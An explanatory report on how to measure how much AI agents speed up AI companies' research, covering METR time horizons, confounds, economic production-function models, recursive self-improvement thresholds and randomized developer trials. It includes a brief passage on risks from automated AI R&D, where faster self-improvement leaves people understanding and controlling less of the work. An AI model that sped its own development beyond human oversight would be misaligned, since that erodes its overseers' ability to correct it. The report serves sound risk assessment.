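# Measuring How Much AI Speeds Up a Research Organization

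## What research acceleration means and why task scores do not measure it

Research acceleration is the factor by which an organization's research goes faster with artificial intelligence (AI) than without it. If a laboratory makes in six months the progress that would take a year without AI, its research acceleration is 2. This measure attracts the most attention at companies that build AI, because they use their own models to build the next ones, a practice that people from leading AI companies described at a workshop in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported on the workshop in *When AI Builds AI*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They noted that researchers often start using a new model before the public can.

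Much of this work now goes through agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor, with limited human input. A developer can run many copies, called instances, at once, so a company with a few hundred researchers can have thousands of instances running alongside them. Even people inside such a company can find it hard to tell how much faster its research goes than it would without agents. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

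### Four quantities that go by the name of speedup

Part of the difficulty is that people use "acceleration" to mean several things. An invented laboratory shows how much these meanings can differ. It employs 100 researchers, who each work 40 hours a week, split evenly between writing code and everything else, such as choosing questions, reading results and debating what to try next. It also has a computer cluster for testing ideas. This experiment compute is separate from the computing power that trains the final model.

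Task speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a script that used to take a researcher ten hours now takes two with AI, the task speedup is 5.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's total useful output, as if that person had more hours in the day. If agents cut the 20 hours of coding in a 40-hour week to 4 and leave the other 20 hours unchanged, the same work takes 24 hours. The uplift is 40/24, or about 1.7.

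Before it had agents, the laboratory finished 300 experiments a week. Its researchers can now set up 500 a week, but the cluster has room for only 360, so the whole organization's output of finished experiments has grown by a factor of 1.2. The cluster has become the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Counting lines of code would give a much larger factor, because agents also write dashboards and small utilities that nobody would have written by hand.

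The researchers always ran their most promising ideas first, so the 60 extra experiments a week test less promising ones. The laboratory's models therefore improve 1.1 times as fast as they would without agents, and this figure is the research acceleration. In the same week, AI speeds up the laboratory's work by a factor of 5, 1.7, 1.2 or 1.1, depending on what is measured.

They do not necessarily shrink in that order. A laboratory with idle computers could have its AI agents run hundreds of experiments that no one had time for, and its output might then grow by more than the uplift of a typical researcher.

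Estimates for Anthropic show a similar spread. Thomas Kwa is a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His simplest economic model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. On that model, eight times the code implies a researcher uplift of about 2.8 and research that goes about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa presents the modeling as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and the figures fall if the new code is wordier or less useful than the old. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic employees in informal polls that October put their own speedup at up to 12 times. METR reviewed internal data and estimated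 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, from all causes together.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known score for agents, METR's time horizon, measures none of these quantities. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for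 each human task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a separate note for METR (2026), Kwa explains what such a number means using Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon is not how long the model worked. The model also could not do every task up to that length. METR illustrates this second point with GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

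The number is also imprecise. For Opus 4.5 the 95% confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the data, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry traced much of the uncertainty to having only about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours. He also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Since May 2026 METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the score is least reliable for the most capable models. Kwa trusts the trend more than any single reading. Over the long run the horizon doubled every six to seven months, but in the nine months after METR's first paper it grew about sixfold, doubling about every three and a half months.

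### Why one agent's score does not give an organization's speed

Even if METR could measure the horizon perfectly, the invented laboratory would not learn how fast its research was going, partly because it runs many instances at once. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The horizon is therefore the same whether a company runs one instance or ten thousand, although the amount of work done is very different. How much the extra instances help depends on the work. A thousand agents can divide up a thousand math problems, but they cannot divide up a long debugging job in which each repair exposes the next fault.

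Agents also help with parts of tasks. An agent that would fail a 20-hour project on its own may write most of the code for it while a researcher handles the difficult decisions. A score for unaided success doesn't count this help. The score can also overstate what the agent can do in real research, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR compares its two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, which is a good deal less than someone who already knows the project could do. Real research includes what the CSET report calls "messy" tasks, with vague goals, a long history or other people to deal with. METR found that agents did worse on messier work.

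People have to steer the agents and check their work. In March 2026, researchers reported in METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, that code maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that recent agents had written and that had passed a standard coding benchmark's automatic tests. If each researcher in the invented laboratory spends 4 hours a week on this kind of review, the old week's work takes 28 hours instead of 24, and the uplift drops from 1.7 to 1.4.

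For this reason, Kwa says that nobody can convert a time horizon into a research speedup without also knowing how long people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a time horizon measured at 50% success gives little help in identifying that work.

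Finally, agents need processors, and a laboratory has a limited number. If the hypothetical laboratory gives a tenth of its cluster to the agents, the cluster can finish 324 experiments a week instead of 360, and the gain in output shrinks from 20% to 8%. A better agent with a longer horizon could shrink the gain further if it used more computing power.

### The counterfactual and the usual confounds

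The figures for the invented laboratory were easy to state because the example included what would have happened without agents. In a real organization, nobody can observe this, so people have to estimate it.

Suppose the laboratory tracks its models on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The score rose 15 points last year and 22 points this year, almost 1.5 times as much. Only part of that increase came from AI agents, because the laboratory also hired people and bought computers this year. With those alone, it would have gained 20 points, so the agents sped up progress by a factor of 22/20, or 1.1. This result depends on the 20, which the laboratory can't look up because the year without agents never happened. For small tasks, researchers can estimate the equivalent figure by randomly choosing which tasks a person does with AI. They can't do this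 for all of Anthropic, because there is no second Anthropic working without Claude to compare it with.

Hiring and buying computers are confounds, meaning things other than AI that changed at the same time and could explain the result. Growth in staff is the most obvious one, and dividing by headcount does not always remove it. Anthropic's code figure counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. As Kwa points out, the average per contributor would fall if salespeople took up coding and rise if occasional coders stopped.

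Computing power may matter more. Kwa estimates that it is currently tripling every year. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated that compute accounts for a little under half of research input. If so, the growth in compute multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 each year, without any help from agents.

Tools also change. A team that adopts a new agent may get a faster testing system in the same quarter, and a before-and-after comparison combines their effects. Agents change every few months. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation, and a study of how people work takes far longer, so the study's results may describe a model that staff have stopped using.

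The hardest confound to handle is that people with agents choose different work. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called two common measures, how much faster current work goes and what fraction of it AI does, nearly useless because having AI changes what a company works on. Kwa reports that people at METR generate plenty of code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. An agent may do such a job twenty times faster than a person, but the job was hardly worth doing. METR (2026) tried to allow for this in a survey by asking about speed and value separately, with value meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

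Confounds can also hide an acceleration. If a company's supply of computers stops growing while its agents get better, its models may keep improving at the same rate, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the agents contribute nothing.

### Why the quantity matters, and how little evidence there was

Developers watch research acceleration because it could feed on itself, with better models speeding up research and faster research producing better models. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that some economic models predict this loop could compress many years of progress into months, and that AI developers have identified research acceleration as a key capability to monitor. The CSET report warns that people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to respond to its results. In a joint 2024 report, the American and British governments'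 AI safety institutes named the rapid pace of change in AI development as a source of risk.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR (2026) had objected in its review of an earlier risk report that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

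The difference between the four quantities has practical consequences. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was well short of a sustained, AI-caused doubling in the overall pace of its AI progress. Kwa calculates that such a doubling would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5. A company could therefore make each of its researchers three times as productive and still truthfully report that its overall pace had not doubled.

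The workshop participants concluded that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was insufficient for measuring, understanding or forecasting the automation of AI research. Toner and colleagues arrange the work on a ladder. They knew of several benchmarks for software engineering and a few for running experiments, but none for coming up with ideas or setting a research strategy. Benchmarks also leave out real working conditions. Companies have better information, such as how they divide spending between staff and computing and the size of the tasks they delegate to AI, but outsiders learn of it almost entirely through patchy, voluntary releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also criticizes reliance on capability benchmarks and proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, among other things.

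Since the workshop, METR has seen a great deal of Anthropic's internal data, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Toner and colleagues doubted that more data would settle the argument. Someone who expects rapid progress can point to the growing share of research tasks that AI does. A skeptic can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, and that the remaining ones will hold up overall progress. It is hard to know whether such a bottleneck exists until it slows progress.

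## How faster tasks turn into faster research

When agents make a task faster, individual researchers produce more, which raises the laboratory's research effort, which improves its algorithms and, in turn, its models. Some of the gain is usually lost at each step. Economists have long used the same arithmetic to study industries from farming to semiconductors.

### When only part of the job gets faster

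The first step follows Amdahl's law, which carries the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Researchers at the invented laboratory spend 20 of their 40 weekly hours coding, so p is 0.5. If agents make coding 10 times faster, those 20 hours shrink to 2, and the same work takes 22 hours. The researcher uplift is 40/22, or 1.82. Coding 100 times faster would raise the uplift only to 1.98, and instant coding would raise it only to 2, because the other 20 hours of work remain.

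Once coding is 10 times faster, the laboratory gains far more from modest help with everything else than from speeding up coding further. If agents also doubled the speed of the other 20 hours of work, the week's work would take 12 hours, an uplift of 3.3.

### When people move their time

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep producing code and other work in the same mix. At the laboratory, that would mean spending less than 4 hours a week on code and more than 36 on everything else. In practice, researchers change the mix. When writing code takes almost no effort, they might test five versions of an idea instead of spending an afternoon arguing about which one to try.

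The benefit of faster coding depends on how well extra code can replace other kinds of work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Here, the price of an input is the time it takes to produce. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and then becomes 10 times faster. If σ is 0, they don't change the ratio of code to other work. If σ is 1, they produce 10 times as much code for each unit of other work, so coding still takes half their time. If σ is 2, they produce 100 times as much, and coding takes up 91% of their time.

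Kwa gives the uplift for researchers who divide their time in the best possible way:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β))^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and g is the speedup on coding. If β is 0.5 and g is 10, the overall speedup is 1.82 when σ is 0, matching Amdahl's law. It rises to 2.3 when σ is 0.5, about 3.2 when σ is 1 (where the formula becomes g^β), and 5.5 when σ is 2. With β still at 0.5, the overall speedup can't exceed 2 when σ is 0 or 4 when σ is 0.5, however large g gets. It has no ceiling when σ is 1 or more.

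The same tenfold speedup in coding can therefore mean an uplift of 1.8 or 5.5, which is one reason Kwa starts his estimate for Anthropic from the volume of code instead. The formula also assumes that people spend their freed hours where they add most to research. Kwa calls this somewhat dubious, because people also write code when it is convenient or fun, or because the organization wants them to.

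### Labor and experiment compute

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. A production function is a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. Here the output is research effort, R, and the inputs are experiment compute, K, and labor, L, which is the number of researchers multiplied by their uplift. R, K and L all equal 1 before agents arrive.

The simplest case is fixed proportions:

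R = min(L, K)

Every experiment needs a set amount of researcher time and computing, so whichever is scarcer limits how many experiments get done. In the invented laboratory, computing was the limit when the cluster couldn't run all the experiments researchers set up.

The next case, Cobb-Douglas, takes its name from the economists Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

R = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. If γ is 0.5, a 1% increase in labor raises research effort by about 0.5%, however much labor there already is.

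The general case has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which can take any value from 0 upward:

R = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This σ measures how easily labor replaces compute, not how easily code replaces other work. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches fixed proportions, and at 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. Labor and compute are complements when σ is below 1, meaning that more of one adds little without more of the other, and substitutes when σ is above 1.

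*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the budget. Greenblatt's rough estimate of the weights is 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. The table uses equal weights.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labor ×4, same compute | Labor ×100, same compute | Labor ×4, compute ×2 |
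|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2.67 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2 | 10 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30 | 2.91 |

At an uplift of 4, the three lower rows are close together, and doubling the compute brings them closer. At an uplift of 100, they range from 2 to 30. A company can therefore ignore most of the argument about σ while its agents give a modest uplift, but anyone forecasting the effect of much better agents needs to know σ. Results from companies with modest uplifts won't help much in estimating it.

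### Whether compute and labor replace each other

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out plausible arguments for and against the idea that more research labor can make up for limited compute. Researchers with more time to think could design their experiments more carefully, choose better ones and learn more from small runs. But someone eventually has to test an idea with a large and expensive run, and more thinking doesn't replace that.

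Whitfill and Wu tried to work out how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute by looking at how the companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily swap one for the other should buy far more compute per researcher, while one that can't should barely change the ratio. They used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that AI did none of the research in that period. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

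They then measured compute differently, as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its biggest models, because a realistic test of an idea requires a larger run as models get larger. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value that means fixed proportions.

In both calculations, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a unit of computing power had fallen, so by that measure they seemed to be choosing the cheaper input over people. But the price of a full-sized experiment had risen even faster than the cost of researchers, and by that measure the companies were paying more and more for something they couldn't do without.

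The data don't show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they estimated it as a third of each company's training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. The ratio itself is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The staff numbers also include people who do no research.

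Better records also wouldn't show how faster thinking affects research, because until recently a company could get more labor only by hiring more people. A researcher who thinks ten times faster might get by with fewer experiments in a way that ten new hires could not.

In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers said that if intellectual labor became abundant, the running time of experiments would be the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computers. METR, by contrast, saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

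As an easy way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If research needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, doubling only one would add almost no progress.

### From better algorithms to better models

Research effort improves algorithms, but developers also improve models by using more training compute. Researchers often combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when a company can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

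Suppose a normal pace of progress is 1, with 0.5 coming from algorithms and 0.5 from training compute. To go twice as fast while its training compute grows as before, the company needs 1.5 from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast as they used to. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of normal progress, 2.5 times would be enough. These are the two ends of the range that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers reasonable.

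Labor has to grow even more than research effort. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, research effort is the square root of labor when compute stays the same, so tripling it takes a researcher uplift of 9. Kwa's figure of about 3.5 for a doubling, from the previous section, uses Greenblatt's weights and has no separate step for training compute. Adding that step, with half of progress coming from training compute, raises the figure to 7.4. Two people who agree about everything that happened inside a company can therefore differ by about a factor of two on the uplift behind a "doubling" if only one of them counts training compute separately.

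In the first example, coding that is 10 times faster gives an uplift of 1.82 under Amdahl's law. By the same steps, research effort and algorithmic progress rise by a factor of 1.35, the square root of 1.82, and the models improve 1.17 times as fast. If researchers shift their time with a σ of 1, the uplift is 3.2 and the models improve 1.39 times as fast.

This calculation assumes that a better algorithm helps as much in a small training run as in a large one, and there is evidence against that. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimated that algorithms for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 at small scale. Some algorithmic progress may therefore help only while training compute keeps growing. But the difference could also arise because developers expected ever larger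 training runs and looked for methods that suited them. A company that ran short of computers might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

### A hundred agents or one researcher a hundred times as fast

So far L has stood for any kind of labor, but ten times the labor can mean ten times as many workers or the same workers going ten times as fast. Researcher uplift makes workers faster, while running more instances adds workers, which usually helps less than an equal increase in speed.

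Amdahl's law explains part of the difference between adding agents and speeding up a researcher. Suppose 90% of a project can be split among people working at the same time, and the other 10% consists of steps that each need the result of the one before. A hundred agents finish the first part 100 times faster but don't speed up the second, so the project goes about 9 times as fast. A researcher who works 100 times faster finishes both parts 100 times sooner, except for time spent waiting for experiments.

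Parallel work is also less efficient, because two agents may unknowingly try the same idea and someone has to combine all the results. Economic models summarize these losses in one exponent, λ (lambda), which turns research effort R into R^λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort has the same effect as ten times the effort without these losses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that λ is hard to estimate because the data determine it only in combination with other unknown quantities.

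The standard formulas also assume that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The formulas imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The same objection applies to copies of an AI model. If one instance can't think of a new design, a thousand copies of it may not either.

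Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents ran out of ideas. The agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Past participants estimated that each 1% improvement in speed took about $2,500 of human labor. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars. Their results come from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

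Agents combine both advantages to some extent, since each agent usually finishes a task faster than a person would. A company gets the full benefit of that speed only when agents don't have to wait for a person to approve the next step.

### Ideas that get harder to find

A company can discover each improvement only once, and it tends to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make those gains a second time. The usual formula for this is

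growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency and δ (delta) is a constant. This β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and is unrelated to the share of time spent on coding. As A grows, the same research effort produces slower growth.

Research effort therefore has to keep rising just to maintain a steady pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled every year. In their example, λ and β both equal 1, and labor and compute have equal weights.

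Suppose agents suddenly double the speed of algorithmic progress. On the first day, this takes twice the research effort, which requires a researcher uplift of 4. But efficiency now grows ninefold a year, so effort must too. Hiring and new computers still supply a factor of three, so agents must supply the other factor of three. Because agents speed up only labor, this requires the uplift to grow ninefold a year, reaching 12 after six months and 36 after a year.

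If the uplift stays at 4, progress gradually slows to its old pace, but the company's algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been without it. At the old rate of tripling each year, that lead equals about seven and a half months of progress.

Steady acceleration is therefore evidence that AI's contribution keeps increasing. Cotra uses this reasoning to infer from Anthropic's doubled pace that the company's researchers may now need an uplift of about 10.

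### Whether the loop sustains itself

The uplift could keep growing without more people or computers if each generation of models were good enough at research to speed up development of the next. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, but a company can double its speed without one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction with a measure similar to the reproduction number of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next cycle of development. The number can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid even when it is below 1.

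In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is above 1. The first is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1%. They take it to be about 1, because both have tripled each year.

Another is the effect of better algorithms on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7 times. The factor is 2.7 because the calculation uses natural logarithms.

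The remaining elasticity is how much research effort increases when models become more capable. The paper has almost no direct evidence for it, so it calculates how large the elasticity would have to be for each capability gain to lead to another of the same size. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, a gain of 6.5 points multiplies research effort by 2.7, which makes algorithms 2.7 times as efficient and adds another 6.5 points.

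For comparison, they roughly estimated the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. On this estimate, the loop probably does not sustain itself yet, although it seems to be getting stronger.

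The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their speedup, and because labor is only part of research effort. If labor and compute have equal weights, a fourfold labor uplift would double research effort, or about 4% a point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the loop depends on the effect of the next point. Each point probably adds more to agents' usefulness now than it did in early 2025.

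The threshold is just as uncertain. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study, and the paper also cites a more recent estimate of tenfold growth. With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the rough estimate of 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort were growing fivefold a year and efficiency still tripled, the threshold would rise to about 22%. Companies could narrow this range by publishing how they divide their research budgets and how much compute they use to train their models.

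In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the loop, partly because they ask what happens once AI can do all the work of developing AI. Every improvement in software then means more researchers, and they find that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it. Estimates of the return to research vary by field. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, along with a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson.

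Even with AI that can do everything a researcher does, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1 and compute stays fixed, progress keeps accelerating when λ is greater than β, that is, when the return is above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1, λ multiplied by the weight of labor has to exceed β, so with equal weights the return has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, the number of computers eventually limits research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. One of their two estimates of σ is above 1 and the other is below.

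Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI can do all research tasks. In his model, research keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve quickly enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it grows too slowly, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress, much as non-coding work does in Amdahl's law. Efficiency is how much research each unit of computing power supplies. If it stalls, the company has to spread the same computers over more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both returns must be above 1 to sustain the acceleration.

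He puts the return for capability at 3.45 and for efficiency at 1.07. Both uncertainty ranges include values below 1. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, AI progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws. He warns that 49% is not the probability that progress will keep accelerating, since he chose the ranges to cover published estimates that are weak.

The higher return depends on Tadepalli's assumption that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, which METR's results for GPT-5 contradict. He uses this assumption to convert time horizons into the share of research that AI can do. He also takes the mix of short and long research tasks from METR's test suite, which METR designed to measure agents and which may differ greatly from a laboratory's workload. His model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show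 whether a compute shortage would stop the acceleration.

His most useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration continues, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. The acceleration continued in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

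## Randomized trials of developers with and without AI

These calculations all start from a task speedup, which nobody can observe directly. If a developer fixes a bug with AI and then fixes it again without AI, the second attempt benefits from the first, so comparing the two times doesn't give the speedup. Researchers therefore use other tasks or other people to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

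Comparing the tasks people do with AI to the tasks they do without it is an unreliable way to measure speedup. Suppose developers at the invented laboratory average one hour on tasks they do with AI and three hours on the rest. AI may have saved no time, because the developers may use it for small tasks and do the hard ones themselves. This is a selection effect, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

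In a randomized trial, chance decides which developers get AI, or which tasks they do with it. Over many random assignments, hard tasks, tired developers, badly documented code and differences nobody recorded end up about equally in both groups. The average time without AI is then a fair estimate of how long the AI tasks would have taken without it. With few assignments, one group can still get harder work by chance, so the confidence interval is wide.

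Researchers can randomly assign AI access by developer or by task. Developers differ so much in speed that assigning it by developer requires many participants. When researchers assign it by task, each developer works both with and without AI, so differences between developers matter much less. In both designs, participants know whether they have AI, which may change how they work.

### Early trials that found gains

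The early trials tested assistants that suggest code while a programmer types, not agents. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. A random 45 got GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines and whole functions. The other 50 could use anything else, including web search. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed, and 12 automatic tests determined when a programmer had finished.

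The programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a task speedup of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved was 21% to 89%, which corresponds to speedups of 1.3 to 9. Only 35 people in each group finished, and the averages exclude everyone who didn't. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

The task suited Copilot because simple web servers are a standard exercise, and the model had probably been trained on many similar programs. The programmers also started from a nearly empty project, so Copilot's code didn't have to fit in with years of existing code.

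*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work instead of a set exercise. Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each ran an experiment in 2022 or 2023 to decide how widely to adopt Copilot. Each company gave some randomly chosen developers access before the others. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26%.

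The companies randomized access to Copilot, but developers decided whether to use it. In the first two weeks, 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. To estimate the effect of using Copilot, the researchers divided the difference in output between developers with and without access by the difference in use. For example, if an offer persuades 40 of 100 developers to use a tool, and the group's output rises by 10%, then the tool raised the output of those 40 by about 25%. This assumes that the offer affects output only through use of the tool. The estimate also applies only to people whom an offer can persuade, who may benefit more or less than their colleagues.

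The results were noisy because pull requests are infrequent. Microsoft's developers averaged fewer than one a week and completed none in most weeks. The gain was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The combined gain was 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs affected 42% of its participants. That experiment's estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, but the margin of error was too wide for the estimate to be informative. Including that experiment lowers the combined gain to 21%.

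Counting pull requests also assumes that they stay the same size. Cui and colleagues think this is likely, because each organization has conventions for how much work goes into one. But developers with AI might split their work into smaller pieces or write longer code that does the same thing. The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, where the researchers had no review data, code failed to compile more often.

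In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task than the web server task. The engineers had to add a service that logs messages from a made-up product, starting from ten unfamiliar files of code. The researchers expected this to take between half an hour and two and a half hours. A random half of the engineers used three of Google's AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code to fit its surroundings, and wrote code from a description.

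The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the others. After adjusting for factors such as seniority and hours of coding per day, the researchers estimated that AI saved about 21% of the time. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the tools may have made no difference. Paradis and colleagues think their gain was smaller than the one in the web server trial mainly because they studied full-time Google engineers rather than freelancers with very varied experience. They also acknowledge the risk of bias in evaluating their own company's tools.

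The engineers knew Google's systems but not the specific code they worked on, and the instructions told them exactly what to build. An assistant can help a lot here because it saves people from looking up how things work. In the Microsoft data, too, gains were larger for recent hires and junior staff. None of these trials measured how long experts take to do real work on code they know well, which is closer to what senior researchers at an AI company do.

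### METR's trial of experienced developers

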